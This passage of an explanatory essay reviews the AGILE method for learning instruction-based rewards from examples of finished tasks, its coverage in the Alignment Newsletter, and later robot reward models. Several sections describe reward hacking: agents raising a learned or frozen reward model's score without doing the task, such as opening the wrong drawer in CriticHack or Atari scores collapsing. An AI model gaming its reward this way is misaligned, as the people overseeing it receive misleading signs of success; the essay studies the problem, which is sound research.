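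Errors in the reward model could also explain the gap. Its 99.5% accuracy applies to states that agents visited during the original training. A policy that has to find new solutions will reach different states, and a frozen reward model can't learn from any mistakes it makes there. The policy's modelled reward during fine-tuning would help to distinguish the two explanations. If it was high while the true success rate stayed at 69.3%, the policy was collecting false rewards. If it was low, the policy was failing to find rewarded states, as Shah supposed.

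### The same question in simulated houses

Fu and colleagues compared how well rewards and policies transfer in a more realistic setting. Their agent moved through simulated houses, following instructions such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed". The dataset had 1,413 tasks and 76 house layouts. They tested several methods on new tasks in familiar houses and on tasks in new houses. One method was their own version of AGILE, which set $\rho$ to 25% and replaced A3C with DQN, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

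| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that copies the best actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| AGILE with DQN | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% |
| GAIL with an exact solver | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Fu and colleagues' inverse reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Reward model trained on the ground-truth reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

AGILE did poorly here, solving 40.9% of the training tasks that only required going somewhere and none of those that required moving an object. Fu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning a reward while the policy is still learning by trial and error. Their version of GAIL, which avoids this problem by calculating the best policy exactly from a complete map of the house, did far better on the training tasks.

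In new houses, Fu and colleagues' method, which learns rewards, succeeded more than four times as often as the copied policy. But this comparison favours the learned reward, because the exact solver could use it to work out a new plan for each house, while the copied policy had to act immediately. When DQN learned from the same reward by trial and error, its success rate in new houses was only 8.0%, about the same as the copied policy's.

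Even the reward model trained on the ground truth gave only 9.2% in new houses with DQN, compared with 65.7% with the exact solver. Adding a reward for progress towards the goal raised the DQN result to 57.5%. An agent that explores poorly can therefore fail even with a good reward, which supports the general idea behind Shah's explanation. The result also shows a risk in his proposed experiment, because these DQN agents started from scratch and almost never found the goal by chance. This should matter less in GridLU, because plain A3C learned the spatial relations there from a random start.

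Fine-tuning an existing policy on a learned reward has since worked on real robots. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that takes language instructions and use it to adapt a policy to tasks for which they have no demonstrations. They report that this improved the performance of a two-armed robot's pre-trained policy fivefold.

### Building shapes from blocks

GridLU-Arrangements is closer to AGILE's purpose, because nobody wrote a reward for its task. It has nine arrangement words, including "square", "line", "circle", "snake" and "connected". An instruction can give the word alone or add one of three colours, which makes 36 instructions. In half of the episodes, the grid contains four blocks of one colour. In the other half, it contains four blocks in each of two colours, and the agent has to build the shape from the colour named in the instruction. Episodes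 last 45 steps.

The positive examples came from a program that drew each shape in random positions, orientations and colours. The authors suggest that pictures with human labels could replace it in a real application. They used 100,000 examples, and counted about 390 million possible goal states. For the square, for instance, the count is

$$16 \times 3 \times 25 \times 5{,}985 \times 2 = 14{,}364{,}000$$

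The total number of goal states is the product of the number of possible positions for the square, colours for the square, positions for the agent, ways to place four other blocks in the remaining 21 cells, and ways to colour those blocks. The paper describes 100,000 goal states as "less than 0.3%" of the total. The share is about 0.026%, or one in 3,900, so the paper understates its result by a factor of ten.

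But most of that variety is irrelevant to the instructions. The nine arrangements have only 434 possible placements, or 1,302 if colour counts. The rest of the variety comes from the agent's position and the blocks of the wrong colour. The 100,000 examples therefore include each coloured placement about 77 times on average, and the reward model mainly has to learn to ignore everything else.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained AGILE from ten random seeds, for 100 million steps each, and saved copies of the networks along the way. They chose the policy and reward model to evaluate by how much reward the policy earned from its own reward model. This procedure is fair in that it needs no ground-truth reward, so it could be used in a real application. But a policy can earn reward more easily from a lenient reward model, so the rule could favour a pair whose reward model accepts wrong shapes. The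 result also describes only the selected pair and doesn't show how much the ten runs varied.

The authors then looked at the final state of 200 episodes and judged that the agent had built the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded in 92% of the episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight. In the episodes with eight blocks, it tended towards the right arrangement, but blocks of the other colour got in its way and it could not recover.

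By this account the policy was at fault, which is plausible because an agent carrying a block in GridLU can't pass through the others, and clearing them away uses up some of its 45 steps. But the reward model's task was also much harder in these episodes. Four-block scenes have only 32,550 goal states, because there are no other blocks to place. The examples followed the same distribution as the episodes, so about 50,000 of them should have shown four-block scenes. Even allowing for repeats, the reward model had probably trained on more than half of the four-block goal states. For eight-block scenes the share was close to one in 8,000.

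The authors could have separated the two explanations by comparing their own judgments of the failed episodes with the reward model's classifications. If the reward model had accepted the wrong shapes, it would be part of the problem; otherwise, the failures would point to the policy. The task also has no ground-truth reward, and therefore no A3C-RP result to show how well an agent with a perfect reward would have performed with eight blocks.

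## Why the Alignment Newsletter featured the paper, and what examples can specify

Issue 11 of the Alignment Newsletter, dated 18 June 2018, put the AGILE preprint first among its highlights and filed it under "Learning human intent". Rohin Shah liked the paper for two reasons. AGILE separates "what to do" from "how to do it", and he thought knowledge of what to do was more likely to generalise to new circumstances. He was also happy to see research on learning what people want use adversarial training, because it leads to a natural curriculum. He considered this key to many systems, most notably AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

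Shah qualified the first reason by pointing out that learning any reward function also separates the two. Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning already did this in 2000. AGILE differs because it learns the reward from examples of finished tasks rather than from behaviour.

The comparison with AlphaZero only partly holds. Training gets harder in both systems as the learner improves, but the rules of chess determine who won each game, while AGILE has no independent check on whether the agent succeeded. AlphaZero's results are therefore weak evidence that adversarial training can learn what people want. Shah also had reservations about near misses that the discarding rule might protect and about the agent's poor recovery when red squares became immovable.

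The paper addresses reward specification, though the newsletter entry doesn't use that term. This is the problem of stating a task so that the reward an agent maximises matches what people want.

### The argument for examples

The case for specifying tasks this way depends on three premises, which the paper does not set out as a list:

1. People can recognise a finished task more easily than they can program a test for it.
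2. Examples of finished tasks are enough for a network to learn that test.
3. The learned test stays accurate while an agent optimises against it.

If all three are true, people can specify a task by collecting examples of it, and nobody has to write a reward function.

Jan Leike, who worked on AGILE, was also first author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). This DeepMind research agenda similarly assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues compare this to the computer science problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is quick. As exceptions, they note that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than answering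 it, and that people can't directly evaluate some outcomes, such as the delayed effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

AGILE needs a slightly different assumption, that recognising a result is easier than programming a test for it. The round trip is a poor example, since a few lines of code can check one. Examples are most useful for tasks that people can judge but can't easily define, such as tidying a room.

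### Who supplies the examples

The AGILE experiments show that a network can learn from examples, but they barely test whether people can supply examples more easily than code. In GridLU-Arrangements, a program generated all 100,000 examples. Whoever wrote it had to define each of the nine shapes exactly, including whether its mirror image counts. The same definitions would have been enough for a reward function, which could compare the blocks with a stored list of the 434 possible placements. Bahdanau and colleagues acknowledge that they could have written such a function, but they chose not to so that the task would resemble a realistic application.

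They expect human annotation to often be much more viable than programming in the real world. The labour would depend on the number of examples. At ten seconds each, 100,000 labels would take one person about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, which is far longer than it would take to program the nine shapes. For tidying a room, labelling might be worth the time, because nobody knows how to write the program.

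Recognising a finished task isn't quite enough either, because AGILE needs positive examples, so somebody has to find or build scenes in which the task is already done. A person could instead label the agent's own attempts, but an untrained agent almost never succeeds, so nearly all the labels would be "no". In the arrangement experiment, the only human judgments were the authors' own assessments of the final states. This was a practical way to evaluate the agent, and it supports the claim that people can recognise these results without a program.

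### What a picture of the result leaves out

In GridLU-Relations the reward model became almost perfectly accurate, so examples can be enough to specify a goal when the final image shows everything that matters. As an example of when it doesn't, suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table, and the shortest route knocks over a vase.

If the pieces of a broken vase are visible at the end, AGILE might learn to avoid breaking vases even though no one mentioned them. The stored examples show no broken vases, while some of the agent's states do, so the reward model can learn to treat the pieces as a sign of failure. But this protection is accidental, and it disappears if the vase is outside the picture. The careful and the careless robot then produce the same final image, and a reward model that receives only the instruction and the image must give them the same score.

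The careless robot may even earn more in total, because AGILE's total reward is higher when the task is finished sooner. The images along the way don't help to penalise the breakage, since an unfinished task earns 0, the lowest reward AGILE can give, whether or not the vase is broken.

Leike and colleagues include such side effects in their list of specification problems. They argue that if acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function avoids every problem on the list. The reward function in their proof depends on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, which AGILE's reward model has no access to.

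Many newer reward models for robots take video as input, which helps. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what happened before. Longer recordings give better evidence but are harder to use while the robot is still working. Evaluating language models poses a similar problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an evaluator that discards the intermediate steps cannot distinguish a rigorous derivation from a guess with invented reasoning attached.

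The newsletter issue that featured AGILE also covered Alex Turner's "whitelisting", a proposal aimed directly at preventing broken vases. It penalises an agent for turning one kind of object into another unless the change is on an approved list, which could include slicing a carrot but would not include breaking a vase. Demonstrations can supply the list, because any change they contain counts as acceptable. Like AGILE, this specifies behaviour by example, but the examples have to show the whole process.

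Learning from examples of success also requires examples to contrast them with. AGILE uses the agent's own states, while *RoboReward* creates failures from videos of successful robots by pairing a video with an instruction the robot did not carry out or by cutting the video short. Żołna and colleagues had used much the same two techniques in BabyAI. When the RoboReward team left out these artificial failures and kept only a smaller set of real ones, the average error of their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on a five-point scale.

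### Optimising against the learned test

AGILE's reward model keeps training on the agent's states, so if it rewards a wrong state, that state's score should later fall, unless the discarding rule first removes the state from the training data. A frozen reward model would not correct this error.

Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers fully trained a reward model, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Shah's proposal to retrain an AGILE policy from scratch on a frozen reward model could fail in the same way.

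Reusing a reward model can therefore conflict with keeping it accurate. Bahdanau and colleagues froze theirs when they made the red squares immovable, but they could have kept training it. The stored pictures of finished tasks were still correct, and the agent's new attempts could have served as negatives. That would have shown whether a reward model can adapt to new conditions without new examples of finished tasks.

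AGILE's automatic correction is also cruder than the one in the DeepMind agenda, where a person gives feedback throughout training and can spot an agent exploiting the reward model. The agenda points out that exploits must be distinguished from creative solutions, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended. AGILE's labels don't make this distinction, so the method depends on the discarding rule and on generalisation from the stored examples to keep rewarding unusual successes.

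### Learning from demonstrations instead

Fu and colleagues also learn rewards for instructions, but from demonstrations rather than final states. They assume that an expert chooses a route with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For an instruction $c$, the reward function $r_\theta$ changes in the direction

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\text{expert}}(s,a)-\rho_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a,c)$$

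Here $\rho_{\text{expert}}(s,a)$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho_\theta(s,a)$ is how often the best policy for the current reward does. The reward rises for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than this policy does, and falls for those the expert visits less often.

AGILE also raises the scores of its examples and lowers those of the agent's states. The two methods differ once the agent's states match the examples. In Fu and colleagues' method, the bracket becomes zero, so the reward function stops changing. An ideal discriminator trained on AGILE's uncorrected labels would output 0.5 everywhere, whatever the task was. Fu and colleagues therefore criticise AGILE for not guaranteeing that a policy trained on its reward in a new environment will behave like the expert. Their results give this criticism some support, since GAIL with an exact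 solver matched their method on the training tasks but did worse in new houses.

Demonstrations also contain more information than final states. If every expert walks around the vase, this method can learn a negative reward for knocking it over, as long as the vase is visible when it happens. However, the method needs a complete map of every training house and ten demonstrations per task. Fu and colleagues computed the demonstrations from a ground-truth reward instead of collecting them from people, and generated the commands from a fixed grammar, with forms such as "go to X" and "move X to Y".

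The learned rewards were also imperfect. A common error was rewarding the agent for carrying an object to its destination without putting it down. Some commands were also ambiguous, since a house might contain two beds. More detailed demonstrations reduce the specification problem, but the reward model still has to learn which details matter.

### AGILE in DeepMind's reward-modelling agenda

Leike and colleagues published their agenda in November 2018, five months after the newsletter featured AGILE. They propose to learn a reward function from a user's feedback and train an agent to maximise it, and they describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". They cite AGILE at least five times:

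- as an example of learning a reward from goal states
- as evidence that fine-tuning can sometimes recover a policy if the reward model is still intact
- as one of several cases in which agents learned from a learned reward without exploiting it
- as a model for rewards that depend on language instructions
- in support of the suggestion that learned rewards may generalise more easily than behaviour

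AGILE supports some of these uses better than others. It clearly shows that a reward can be learned from goal states and conditioned on instructions. The evidence for recovery is weaker, because fine-tuning restored only part of the performance lost when red squares became immovable. Success in GridLU is also little evidence that a learned reward would resist exploitation in richer environments, where an agent has many more ways to produce a misleading image. Leike and colleagues call exploitation "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

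AGILE was thus a useful early example for the agenda rather than its foundation. The agenda mainly proposes that a person give feedback while the agent trains, which AGILE does not include. The agenda also proposes that trained agents help people evaluate work too complex to judge alone, for instance by summarising the plot of a novel that another agent has written. A fixed set of finished examples offers no comparable way to cover tasks whose completion people cannot already recognise.

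### How models learn rewards for instructions now

AGILE used instructions written in a formal grammar, with the hope of moving to ordinary language. Felix Hill, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on a method that passes instructions through a pretrained language model before they reach the agent. A later issue of the Alignment Newsletter reported that, with this method, an agent trained on template commands could follow differently worded commands from people. The reviewer liked the approach but warned that language may not contain enough information to convey complex preferences.

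Pretraining is now standard for reward models as well. Zhang and colleagues' survey of robot rewards finds that most methods specify the goal in language. The simplest use a pretrained vision-language model without further training. For example, they ask it whether the task is complete and use the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Others train on the order of events in successful demonstrations, on comparisons between attempts, or on videos labelled with progress scores. Where a simulator provides object positions, a language model can write the reward function as code. *Masked IRL* (2025) is closer to Fu and colleagues' approach because it learns from demonstrations combined with language, but it uses a pretrained language model to process the instruction.

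Vision-language models used as rewards without further training can be easy to exploit. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training but the agent never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as robot rewards mainly because agents learned to raise the predicted progress without solving the task. When its own specialised model failed, it was more often because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from.

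Specialised training has produced useful rewards on real robots. The RoboReward team trained a robot arm on two new tasks and measured success on each over 20 trials. With rewards from a person, success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 75%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 90%. With rewards from the team's 8-billion-parameter model, the robot reached 50% and 80%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, it reached only 10% and 45%. In separate simulations, learned progress scores worked much better than a learned yes-or-no reward, the kind AGILE uses.

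The wording of an instruction can still change the score a reward model gives. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave reward models the same robot videos with differently worded instructions. Some rewordings changed a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. With these rewordings, GPT-5.1 gave both a failing and a passing score to 30% of the videos, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so for 61%. The two RoboReward models did so for far fewer, 9% and 11%. Neither that paper nor *RoboReward* cites AGILE, so their similarities to it are not evidence that they drew on it.

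Accuracy on recorded videos doesn't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used frozen reward models to train simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One of these models, Robometer, seemed accurate because it scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The table shows how training changed the robots' behaviour, in percentage points.

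| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one | Opened the wrong one at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Simulator's true result | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 | +4.7 |

Most of the untrained robot's failures achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher, so training replaced those low-scoring failures with a mixture of opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one. The success rate alone would have shown an improvement. The problem also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after Robometer training, compared with 10.0% after training on the true result.

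Continuing to train the reward model, as AGILE does, might correct this error, but AGILE's rule discards high-scoring states, and wrong-drawer attempts score almost as high as successes. Luo and colleagues instead re-rendered the robot's attempts with every object not named in the instruction back in its original position, and scored those images. This removed the reward for opening the wrong drawer, and wrong-drawer failures hardly increased. But it also hides side effects from the reward model. A robot that opened both drawers would still get full credit, and a vase it broke would appear intact.
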